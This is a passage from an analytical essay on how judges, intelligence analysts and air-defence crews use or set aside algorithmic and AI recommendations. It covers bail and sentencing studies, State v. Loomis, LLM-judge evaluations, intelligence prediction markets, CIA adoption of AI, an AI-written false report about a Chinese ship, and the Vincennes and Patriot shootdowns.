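A recommendation can change a judge's decision without giving the judge any new information. Kentucky judges could already see defendants' risk categories in June 2011, when a new law recommended that they stop requiring money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Before the law, about 90% of cases fell into those two categories, but judges released only 32% of those defendants without money bail.

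*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared cases in which the law recommended release without money bail with high-risk cases, for which it recommended nothing. Decisions to release without money bail rose by about 50%. Part of the rise may be because the law also required judges to consider the risk category, which Albright estimates they had already been doing in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, the recommendation alone increased such decisions by 30% to 40% among defendants close to the cutoff for high risk. They also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, whom judges could easily have recognized as safe without a score.

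Albright's explanation is that the law made mistakes less risky for judges, because some of the blame may go to the legislature if a defendant commits a crime after the judge follows the recommendation. If so, fear of blame had been keeping low-risk people in jail, and a more accurate tool would have done little for them until somebody also protected judges from blame for using it.

The data fit this explanation but don't prove it. Albright measured bail decisions, not blame, and Kentucky judges may have thought they should respect the legislature's wishes. In the survey experiment by Ozer and colleagues, a judge who followed an algorithm didn't escape blame, but a law passed by elected politicians may protect judges from blame better than software does. In a shorter summary, Albright more cautiously attributes the effect to recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions".

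Something similar may have happened in Virginia, which also introduced a score for sex offenders. The score could only be used to recommend longer sentences, but after it was introduced, sentences for rape fell by about 24% and the chance of prison or jail fell by 5 percentage points. Stevenson and Doleac think judges felt safer being lenient when they could point to a low score, and several judges told them so. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after a prisoner whose crimes while on leave featured in attack advertisements during the 1988 presidential election.

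Judges can also use a tool to justify being harsh. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* examined bail judges facing competitive elections. Just before an election, they were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and they returned to normal shortly afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed. The tool's accuracy had not changed in those few weeks either, so the judges were probably responding to public scrutiny.

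### State v. Loomis

A court that worries about judges using risk scores to avoid responsibility for their decisions can require them to give other reasons. Wisconsin's Supreme Court did this in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors had accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. His presentence report included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

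Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. The company that made COMPAS kept its method secret, so he couldn't check or challenge the score. He also argued that the score took account of his sex and was based on how groups of similar people behaved, while he was entitled to a sentence based on his own case.

The court upheld the sentence, accepting that the judge had other reasons for it. But it ruled that judges may not use a COMPAS score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat it as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community. Judges must explain what else supports the sentence. Reports containing the scores must also carry a warning to judges about the tool's limits, including the secrecy of its method, its reliance on group data, and concerns that it rates minority offenders as riskier than they are.

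*Loomis* therefore requires judges in Wisconsin to decide sentences themselves, even if the risk tool forecasts reoffending better than they do. Like the EU's limits on solely automated decisions, this requirement keeps a person responsible for the decision.

The ruling's practical effect is harder to see. A high score can sway a judge, who may then find enough in the criminal record to justify the sentence without it. In Virginia, a difference of a few points around the cutoff changed sentences, but an appeal court reading any one of those cases would probably have found other reasons for the result. Stevenson and Doleac comment that courts have done little to restrict the use of such tools. An appeal court could learn more by comparing a judge's sentences with and without the score across many similar cases, but appeals don't usually involve such comparisons.

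### Language models and the meaning of "accuracy"

Researchers have recently begun comparing judges with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. These models can read a whole case and propose a ruling, so they do much more of a judge's job than a checklist does. It is also less clear what would make their answers accurate.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave a simulated war crimes appeal to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. In an earlier experiment, 31 US federal judges had decided the same appeal. Versions of the case varied in whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent had a strong effect on GPT-4o's rulings and sympathy didn't, whereas the judges responded to sympathy.

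If accuracy means following precedent, the model did better. But no later event can show which rulings were right, as a missed court date can at bail. University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* notes that being swayed by "legally irrelevant" factors could be a sign of human fallibility or of superior wisdom. The youth of Virginia's offenders raises the same question, since it is irrelevant or essential depending on what the sentence is for. Posner has also argued in a lecture that AI is unlikely to replace human judges soon, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

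*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) measured sentencing accuracy by comparing each model's sentence with the average sentence a group of judges gave in the same case. Every model was closer to the average than the judges were. The paper accepts that nobody knows the correct sentence, but it treats the judges' average as a minimal standard and concludes that a model closer to that average than the judges must also be closer to any plausible correct answer.

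A model can be closer to the judges' average sentence than individual judges typically are without being closer to the right sentence. Suppose three judges give sentences of two, four and nine years, and a model gives six. The judges' average is five years, so the model is off by one year, while the judges are off by 2.7 on average. If the right sentence is three years, the model is off by three years and the judges are still off by 2.7 on average. The model looked more accurate in the first comparison because the harsh judge had raised the average. If all the judges in a state were too harsh, a model could match them perfectly and be just as unfair.

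The study provides evidence of consistency, which is valuable in itself because a defendant's sentence shouldn't depend on which judge hears the case. A model could warn judges when their sentences are far from what their colleagues would impose. But a judge who departs from the average may have noticed something important about the case, and this measure would count the departure as an error.

Some judges and scholars have also suggested that language models could make rulings more objective by providing evidence of how ordinary people understand a legal text. Pruss and Allen call this a false promise in *Against AI Jurisprudence*.

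### Data that would settle the disagreement

Courts could learn much more about overrides by asking judges to record their own estimate of the risk and their intended decision before seeing a score. Each explanation of an override would then produce a different pattern in the data.

| Explanation for the override | Judge's own estimate of the risk | What defendants later do |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Differs from the tool's | Closer to the tool's forecast |
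| Extra information | Differs from the tool's | Closer to the judge's forecast |
| A different aim | Close to the tool's | Consistent with both forecasts |

Judges could also write down why they overrode the tool, but people often invent plausible reasons after deciding. A risk estimate made before the judge sees the score is harder to adjust to fit the decision.

The missing outcomes are a harder problem. A court could release a random sample of borderline defendants whom judges would otherwise have jailed, perhaps only those facing nonviolent charges, and see what they did. This would show whether judges' private doubts about them were justified. Some would miss court or commit crimes, so the court would need public consent. But courts already do harm by jailing people who would have behaved, and they don't learn from those cases whether the judges' doubts were right.

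Such studies need to be large. In the mid-Atlantic city, the misconduct rate averaged about 16%, and the gap between the judges and the tool was 2.4 percentage points. A trial would need about 3,400 released defendants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 16% to 13.6%. The Wisconsin trial had about 1,900 cases in total, so it could easily have missed a difference of that size.

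For sentencing, courts would also have to follow offenders for years after their release, because a long sentence can postpone a crime instead of preventing it. These records could show how many crimes result from giving young offenders shorter sentences, how much prison time those sentences spare them, and whether black and white offenders of the same age receive the same leniency. A state's legislature should decide how many extra crimes to accept to spare a 20-year-old a year in prison, but Virginia's legislature left that decision to each judge.

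## Intelligence analysis: why more accurate forecasts went unused

Intelligence analysts have less excuse than judges for setting aside a good forecast. A judge may be showing mercy, but an analyst's job is to tell policymakers what is happening abroad and what is likely to happen next. If proof of accuracy were enough to change officials' behaviour, it should have changed how analysts worked. Between 2010 and 2020, US intelligence agencies paid for two forecasting projects that seem to have been more accurate than their ordinary reports, yet the forecasts hardly ever appeared in those reports.

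Both projects pooled forecasts made by people, one through market prices and the other through a statistical formula, and neither used AI. Still, analysts had to decide, much as a judge with a risk score does, whether to rely on a number that a mechanical procedure had produced. They had less to lose than a judge by using it, since an analyst can quote a forecast and then disagree with it.

### The prediction market and the forecasting competition

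In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Suppose a contract pays 100 points if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a certain date, and its price is 60 points. An analyst who puts the chance at 80% expects to gain 20 points on each contract, so they buy, which pushes the price up. Someone who puts the chance at 40% sells, which pushes it down. The price therefore serves as the traders' joint estimate of the probability.

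The Intelligence Community Prediction Market opened in 2010 on a classified network. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence launched it with IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies. The market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022). Participants traded in points because real money could have created conflicts of interest.

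IARPA also funded a competition called Aggregative Contingent Estimation, or ACE, from 2010 to 2015. Teams of researchers competed to get the best results from prediction polls, in which members of the public stated a probability instead of trading. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It trained people to avoid common biases and to start from how often similar events had happened, and it put them in teams. It also identified the best forecasters and gave their answers more weight. If three people say 50%, 60% and 90%, the plain average is 67%. If the third has an excellent record and counts three times as much as each of the others, the average rises to 76%.

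No agency took on the market permanently. The National Intelligence Council took responsibility for it, then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that running a finished system was outside their job of developing new methods. Funding ran out in 2020. One person interviewed by Samotin and colleagues estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited the market, or one or two a year. The agencies used training material from ACE's winning team, but none of the interviewees knew of any attempt to put forecasts from ACE's polls into a finished report.

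### How much better the forecasts were

The main evidence for the market's accuracy is a comparison that two researchers published in 2018. They turned 99 forecasts from 41 highly regarded intelligence reports into questions for the market, which was difficult because the forecasts were in words. In their made-up example, a forecast that a confrontation between two groups could lead to "widespread fighting" becomes a question about whether clashes between them will kill at least 100 people within a single week before a set date.

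Five experienced analysts then read the reports and estimated the probability that each report implied. The researchers compared these estimates with the market's probabilities on the same day. On average, the market's probabilities were about 11 percentage points closer to what happened.

A critic who reanalysed the data in 2019 objected that each reader had to give a personal forecast on the same question before opening a report. People find it hard to put aside an opinion they have just written down, especially when a text is vague enough to fit it. The readers' personal forecasts correlated fairly strongly (0.52) with their readings of the reports, and the readers whose own forecasts were best also found the best forecasts in the reports. The critic concluded that the study had really compared the market with five analysts. Those analysts' own forecasts, made alone and before reading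 anything, were about as accurate as the market's, so pooling may have added little.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. A well-informed reader should often agree with a well-informed report because both reflect the same events. Also, no question went to all five readers, so a reader who happened to get hard questions would score badly on both measures.

But in the reanalysis, the readers' own forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.194, while the probabilities they took from the reports scored 0.252, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Either the reports predicted poorly, or experienced analysts couldn't tell what they meant. On 22 of the 83 questions that had more than one reader, the readers' estimates of the reports' probabilities differed by 50 percentage points or more. Policymakers reading the same reports would presumably have had similar trouble.

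The comparison is therefore fairly good evidence that the market's forecasts predicted events better than the reports' wording did. It is much weaker evidence that the market was more accurate than the analysts who wrote the reports, since nobody asked them for numbers. Market traders could also choose which questions to answer and learned how their forecasts turned out, advantages that an analyst with an assigned topic may lack. Samotin and colleagues add that ACE's forecasts were more accurate than the market's, but their source is a book that Tetlock co-wrote.

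### What 25 officials thought had gone wrong

Between June 2021 and May 2022, Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 people who had produced or used intelligence and knew about the two projects. The interviewees ranged from regional analysts to a national security adviser, and half had spent at least 12 years in government. The researchers grouped the interviewees' answers under five obstacles, and most people mentioned more than one.

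| Obstacle | Share of interviewees | Common complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | Analysts gain nothing by using the forecasts, and no office is in charge of them |
| Lack of interest | 56% | Policymakers can't do much with a probability |
| Doubts or ignorance about accuracy | 48% | Too few people know the forecasts' record |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | Busy analysts have no time for a new tool |
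| Opacity | 8% | People distrust a method they don't know |

These percentages are weak evidence of why forecasts went unused, because the main question was how to make new forecasting projects permanent, not why analysts had ignored the old ones. The researchers could count both a reply that a project needs a senior official to champion it and a complaint that probabilities are useless as "lack of interest". They also found many of the interviewees through earlier forecasting projects, and they accept that the group may not be typical of intelligence staff.

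The low figure for opacity is particularly doubtful. Only two people mentioned it in answer to the main question, but when the researchers asked what information a report should include with a pooled forecast, most answers were about the method behind the forecast. Some people also wanted to know who the forecasters were, or how earlier forecasts had turned out. Opacity might have become a bigger complaint if more analysts had used the market.

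### How the views of reluctance fare

Misplaced distrust partly explains why the forecasts went unused. One analyst said, "I truly did not know it was valuable at all", and had assumed the market's users were bored colleagues without enough to do. This analyst was unaware of the market's value, whereas people in experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues abandoned a model after watching it make mistakes. An analyst who has never seen the market's record might reconsider after seeing it. But 13 of the 25 interviewees did not mention accuracy as an obstacle. Another interviewee thought a few stories about forecasts that had changed a senior official's decision would persuade more analysts than any rigorous study.

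Fear of blame also has some support, but far less than the 60% for bureaucratic politics might suggest, because that category includes everything from career worries to the lack of an office in charge. One interviewee speculated that middle managers would dislike numerical forecasts because these "would create accounts of where they were inaccurate". Analysts can avoid being plainly wrong by writing that violence "could" follow instead of putting the chance at 80%. Quoting the market's figure is safer than giving their own, but readers can still compare it later with what the analyst wrote.

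Other interviewees in the same category described simpler problems. Agencies rewarded analysts for finishing assigned tasks, not for trying new methods. The market gave a junior analyst's forecast the same standing as a senior expert's, which threatened people who had built careers on their expertise. No agency had the job of getting everyone to use the market, and one interviewee said that shared responsibility meant no one was responsible.

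None of the quoted interviewees argued that a named person must answer for an assessment. Sixty per cent supported a rule that analysts must mention pooled forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. This rule would satisfy someone who believes a named person must be answerable, because the analyst would still make the judgment and have to give reasons for it. Opponents expected analysts to treat the rule as a formality. Another interviewee wanted training in how to disagree with the forecasts, which might help prevent that.

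Hardly anyone raised concerns about machine failure, which is unsurprising because the tool could only supply a number to quote. One person did want assurances that nobody had tampered with the forecasts. The charge of hidden risk fits better, because errors are hard to count when forecasts are as vague as the agencies' were. The market recorded its forecasts as numbers, but the researchers who wanted to score the agencies' reports needed five people to guess what the reports meant.

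The second most common obstacle, lack of interest, doesn't fit any of these views. One interviewee said that most major foreign policy decisions don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. Another thought the forecasting tools made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". Ignoring a more accurate forecast can be reasonable. Suppose a government will evacuate an embassy if the chance of an attack is above 10%. Officials can ignore a correction from 20% to 40% because they would evacuate either way, but a correction from 5% to 20% should change their decision.

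An official can't know whether a correction matters without looking at it. Samotin and colleagues also cite experiments in which more precise probabilities influenced national security professionals' decisions. Still, an official who wants to know how to prevent an attack has good reason to be impatient with a slightly better estimate of how likely it is.

### AI forecasters and secret sources

An AI system can now estimate a probability without a crowd of thousands. ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasting, and Metaculus, a forecasting website, let researchers compare AI forecasts with human ones. Matching the best public forecasters is good evidence that a system uses public information well, but it doesn't show that the system would beat an analyst who also has secret sources.

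A hypothetical case shows how much secret information can improve a forecast. Suppose a country tests a missile in 20 weeks out of 100, and no public information distinguishes those weeks from the rest. The best forecast from public information is a 20% chance of a test every week. An analyst also sees intercepted messages, which include an order to fuel a missile in 18 of the 20 weeks with a test and in 4 of the 80 without one.

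| | Weeks | Weeks with a test | Analyst's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuelling order intercepted | 22 | 18 | 82% |
| No fuelling order intercepted | 78 | 2 | 3% |

The public forecaster's Brier score is 0.16 and the analyst's is about 0.05. An AI system could equal the world's best public forecaster and still be much less accurate than the analyst.

It is unclear how often secrets help this much. ACE's forecasters were members of the public, while the market's traders worked in intelligence and used a classified network. If ACE was more accurate, secret information didn't make up for whatever ACE did better. But the two projects pooled forecasts differently, so comparing them can't show how much secrets help.

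An agency could also give an AI system its secret sources, but it would need to test the system on that material. The system's accuracy with public information would be a poor guide, because intercepted messages are often fragmentary and an enemy may have planted them.

Even an excellent forecast is only part of an assessment. The reports in the 2018 comparison contained long explanations of what was driving events, and the forecasts followed from those. Suppose two ceasefires each have a 70% chance of collapse. One is at risk because soldiers haven't been paid, and the other because a commander is preparing an offensive. Paying the soldiers might save the first ceasefire, but in the second case the money could help fund the attack. AI systems can also write explanations, perhaps good ones, but a Brier score doesn't measure their quality.

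### The CIA's turn to AI

The CIA now appears much keener on AI than the agencies were on the prediction market. In a speech on 9 April 2026, Deputy Director Michael Ellis disclosed that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that no person was involved in writing it. Ellis expects AI "co-workers" in all of the CIA's analytic platforms within two years. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* reports that the agency tested 300 AI projects in the past year, though Ellis stressed that people would keep making the important decisions.

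Defense One (2026) reports that Ellis promised AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts" but also said it would help draft key judgments. These are a report's main conclusions, and a busy policymaker may read little else. Analysts who start from an AI system's draft are reviewing a recommendation. Whether they are still doing the thinking depends on how often they go back to the sources and reach a different conclusion.

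In *AI and expertise*, an article on the website of the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin describes intelligence work as already a form of delegation. Policymakers can't sit in on a foreign government's meetings or inspect its missiles, so they leave both the observing and the "sense-making" to an intelligence service. On this account, an analyst who passes some of that work to an AI system is delegating it a second time. A president can still ask the analyst why the agency believes something, but to give a useful answer, the analyst needs to know the evidence as well as the system's conclusion.

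CIA Director John Ratcliffe has argued for adopting AI quickly, saying "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). Like the Department of War's case for speed, his argument is about the danger of delay and is no reason to think that AI-written reports are more accurate than analysts'.

The contrast with the market suggests that senior support matters more to an agency than proof of accuracy. A comparison of accuracy had favoured the market, though the result was disputed, but the market had no powerful sponsor, and many of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed thought it needed one. AI has the support of the CIA's director and deputy director. It also saves analysts work when it drafts a report, while looking up a market price and explaining it adds to their work.

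### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report that military intelligence staff had used AI to write circulated and turned out to be false. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen revealed the episode for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026).

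An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding as a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already airborne, when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and found the mistake. One of CNN's sources believed the episode had "almost started a war".

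*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that the account comes from four anonymous people and that CNN did not specify what the ship was actually carrying or where it was going. *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (IANS, 2026) reports that three senior Democratic senators have asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate the ship incident and the Minab school strike.

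If the account is right, the analyst could have caught the error but didn't, and the officials who did catch it went back to the evidence instead of judging the finished report. Like Petrov during the satellite alarm, they needed information that didn't come from the faulty system. They also needed time, which they had because ships travel slowly.

Intelligence services have made this sort of mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States insisted that another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, but an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. The newer case differs because the report may have taken little work to produce. A standard intelligence report used to take an analyst some effort to write, so its existence was at least weak evidence that somebody had thought about the contents. AI can now produce a report in the same format in moments, so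 readers who still trust the format will trust some claims that nobody has checked.

Checking a system's warnings is especially important when the danger is rare, because even a very accurate system will then give mostly false warnings. If one ship in 10,000 carries nuclear parts, a system that catches every such ship but wrongly flags one innocent ship in 1,000 will raise about ten false alarms for each real one.

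The incident shows how easily a claim can spread through a military command before anyone has tested whether the chatbot that produced it is more accurate than analysts. Schuler notes that, according to CNN, the armed forces and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI output. The incident isn't evidence against delegating to a more accurate system, since nobody had shown that this chatbot was one. It also doesn't show that AI is worse than analysts at this work, because an error rate can't be estimated from one error. The inspectors general could estimate the rate by having analysts check a random sample of AI-assisted reports against the original intelligence.

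### Trials on classified questions

To find out whether analysts are passing over a more accurate forecaster, the agencies would have to score the analysts and the AI system on the same secret questions. Analysts would give one probability before seeing any AI forecast and another afterwards. One copy of the AI system would have the analysts' sources, and a second would have only public ones. Readers who hadn't made forecasts would estimate the probabilities that the analysts' written reports implied.

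| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Analysts alone and AI with secret sources | Whether the AI system is more accurate than the people who could use it |
| AI with and without secret sources | How much the secrets improve its forecasts |
| Analysts who have seen the AI forecast and AI alone | Whether human review adds accuracy |
| Analysts' own numbers and readers' estimates from the reports | How much information the wording loses |

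The trial would need a lot of questions. Suppose the AI system's Brier score is better by 0.02 on average, and the gap has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions. The agencies would need about 800 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if many of them concerned the same crisis. With 50 questions, they would probably find no significant difference and might wrongly announce that people and AI were equally good.

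Such a trial still wouldn't show whether analysts would use the better forecasts. An agency could test this by giving the forecasts to all its offices and randomly dividing the offices into four groups. One group would also receive the forecasts' track record, another would be ordered to address the forecasts in every relevant report, a third would get both the record and the order, and the last would get neither. If the record alone changed analysts' judgments, the main obstacle had been ignorance or distrust. If only the order worked, incentives mattered more. If analysts cited the forecasts but policymakers went on deciding as before, the agency should ask policymakers which probabilities would change their decisions and have its forecasters work on those.

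## Air defence: what human judgment adds when time is short

An air defence officer who doubts a radar track may have less than ten seconds to decide whether to fire at it, while an intelligence analyst who doubts a forecast has time to go back to the sources. The official records of two shootdowns cited in the debate over whether officers should keep a veto don't fully support either side. Supporters of the veto cite 2003, when American missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft after their software reported missiles. Critics cite 1988, when an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner although its computers held correct data about the flight.

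### From detection to firing

Air defence systems such as the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis work through five steps:

1. Radar detects an object and tracks its position, height and speed.
2. The software or an operator classifies the track, for example as a ballistic missile or an aircraft.
3. The software or the crew tries to find out whose it is. The main tool is IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a coded radio question that an aircraft's transponder answers automatically.
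4. The crew or the software decides whether the rules of engagement allow a shot.
5. The launcher fires, and the missile steers itself or receives guidance towards the target. The crew may still be able to abort it in flight.

Early mistakes in identifying an aircraft can be hard to notice later. A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't reply to an identification signal, just as an enemy aircraft wouldn't. Patriot's operators see the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. An operator who looks only at the icon doesn't see the measurements behind it.

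*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how Aegis and Patriot divide this work between crew and machine. The US Navy and Army have different names for their systems' operating modes, but the modes are similar.

| Mode | What the system does | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks objects | Identifies each track and decides whether to fire |
| Semi-automatic | Also identifies threats and picks out targets | Must order each shot |
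| Automatic | Also fires at targets that meet preset conditions | Can stop a shot |

In semi-automatic mode, an air defence system recommends firing and waits for the crew to act. In automatic mode, it fires unless the crew stops it. The difference matters most when the crew runs out of time. If nobody acts, a system in semi-automatic mode holds its fire and may let an attacker through, while one in automatic mode fires and may hit a friendly aircraft or an airliner. The commander who sets the mode therefore chooses in advance which of these errors a slow or confused crew risks making.

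Aegis crews can switch on automatic identification separately from automatic firing, and can limit some functions to a particular area. Patriot crews have less choice. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot on and off for more than 35 years, describes its automatic mode as mostly "all-or-none", with few points at which an operator can influence what the software does next.

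### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The Airbus was on a regular flight to Dubai and had left 27 minutes late. Seven minutes after take-off the Vincennes shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

American officials first said that the plane had been diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour, and outside its normal air corridor. The inquiry contradicted all three claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The inquiry's report, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), draws on the ship's data tapes, which recorded the system's measurements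 second by second.

| | Data in the Aegis system | What crew members reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| Height in the last minute | Climbing, from about 11,000 to 13,000 feet | Descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | Increasing, to about 445 knots |
| IFF reply | Mode III, which all aircraft can send | Also Mode II, with a code they linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, 3 to 4 miles off its centre | Off the line that airliners normally followed |
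| Type of aircraft | No identification of its own | F-14 |

Later accounts often get the last row wrong. The inquiry doesn't support Kahn and colleagues' claim that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the report that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. Its radar operators couldn't tell a large plane from a small one. The Mode III reply was consistent with an airliner but didn't prove the aircraft was one, because Iranian military aircraft used that mode too.

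The crew entered the labels on the track. One operator marked it "unknown-assumed enemy" as it left the coast, and another later tagged it "F-14" on the large display in front of the captain. Anyone checking the display for the system's identification of the aircraft would have seen the crew's mistaken one.

That mistake began with a separate IFF device, which followed a moving target only if the operator adjusted it by hand. An operator had pointed it at the plane on the runway and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the plane flew on. Investigators think the device picked up a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, whose signal travelled unusually far in that day's weather. The operator announced a possible F-14, and several colleagues became convinced that the plane was one.

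One of them then began calling out that the aircraft was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested the cause was "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort new information to fit what they already believe. The inquiry also considered it possible that he had simply confused height and distance. The captain's air warfare adviser passed the report on without checking the console directly in front of him, later explaining that he had no reason to doubt men he knew to be reliable.

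The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots had thrown books and equipment to the floor. An officer stood up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge it. The large displays couldn't show changes in altitude as they happened, so he would have had to look elsewhere to discover that the reports that the aircraft was diving were false.

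Senior officers disagreed about whether a correct report of the airliner's height would have saved it. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the false report of a dive "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, because an attacker at 13,000 feet could still have struck the ship, and the aircraft was heading straight for it without answering warnings.

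The system's correct data never reached the captain, so he didn't weigh it against what his crew told him. He thought he was acting on what the sensors showed. People often describe the case as a crew rejecting a machine's correct advice, which makes it sound more deliberate than it was. The case is good evidence that people can corrupt accurate information on its way to a decision, but weak evidence of algorithm aversion.

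An automatic mode might not have spared the airliner either. If it had been set to fire on any unidentified aircraft that kept approaching and ignored warnings, it would have fired, perhaps sooner than the captain did. He had told his superiors that he would shoot at 20 nautical miles, then waited until about 10 because he had detected none of the radar signals he expected from an attacker. If the system had also required the aircraft to be descending, it would not have fired.

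Another ship nearby, USS Sides, tracked the same plane, and its captain judged it was no threat. He considered how far from his ship it would pass, how poorly suited F-14s were to attacking ships, the lack of radar signals from the plane, and what Iranian aircraft had done before. Like Stanislav Petrov, he used knowledge that wasn't on the screen. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as a regular pilgrim flight and telling an officer, but the officer doesn't remember hearing it. The Sides was 18 miles from the Vincennes and wasn't in a gun battle, though, so its captain had an easier decision to make.

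### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot's main task in the 2003 invasion of Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, and it did this well. Nine Iraqi missiles threatened areas Patriot was defending, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. The batteries fired at all nine, hit eight and probably hit the other, and none of the nine did any damage.

Patriot batteries also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30-day war, so Patriot hit roughly one friendly flight in 20,000. But there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, so the share of engagements that were against friends is more telling. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts it at 18%, or two of the 11 American engagements. An officer who knew only that the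 software rarely mistook an aircraft for a missile could easily have overlooked how often its missile warnings would be wrong.

On 22 March a Patriot battery classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which would have been homing in on the battery's own radar. The battery's crew had less than ten seconds to act. US Central Command concluded that they fired in "perceived self-defense" and within existing procedures (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the jet's IFF had failed, that Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles were too wide, and that its rules of engagement weren't robust enough to protect friendly aircraft. The Tornado's crew probably didn't know about the fault, since the equipment had seemed to them to be working (FlightGlobal, 2004).

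The UK Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary* adds crew training and "autonomous Patriot battery operation" to the causes. "Autonomous" here seems to mean that the battery was working without its headquarters, not that the software could fire by itself. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator approved a shot at a wrongly identified track. Requiring an operator's approval doesn't help much if the operator has nothing to check the software's identification against.

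After the Tornado was shot down, commanders tried to give themselves a chance to check targets before firing. They left the batteries in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready". Hawley believes the officer wanted only to prepare and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for a target with its own radar, found no ballistic missile, and hit the F/A-18.

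People had improvised this safeguard, and it failed because the system had no setting between standby and firing. The tactical director made no considered decision to accept the machine's judgment, and the captain of the Vincennes had made none to reject it. Both had the formal power to veto, but neither knew enough to use it.

In the Tornado's case, the crew had very little information that could have helped them catch the error. IFF gave no friendly reply, the battery was cut off, and the track met the software's definition of a missile. They had only a short time to ask whether its speed and path also fitted a returning jet. Hawley writes that trainees now learn to query the system in this way. In the F/A-18's case, the crew had another chance to catch the error, because an operator can abort a missile in flight. An Army board found that the tactical director had enough evidence to do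 so and recommended a reprimand. Hawley thinks this was hindsight, and that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. If he is right, the tactical director is a good example of what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

More information from outside the battery would have helped most. The Defense Science Board found that the military IFF system "performed very poorly", as it already had in many exercises, and that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. Ships, radar aircraft and other batteries couldn't reliably share and match their tracks. A second radar that detected no missile would have given operators a strong reason to hold fire on the false track. The Board also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft, which protect pilots without relying on an operator to notice anything in ten seconds.

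### How the Army and Navy prepared their crews

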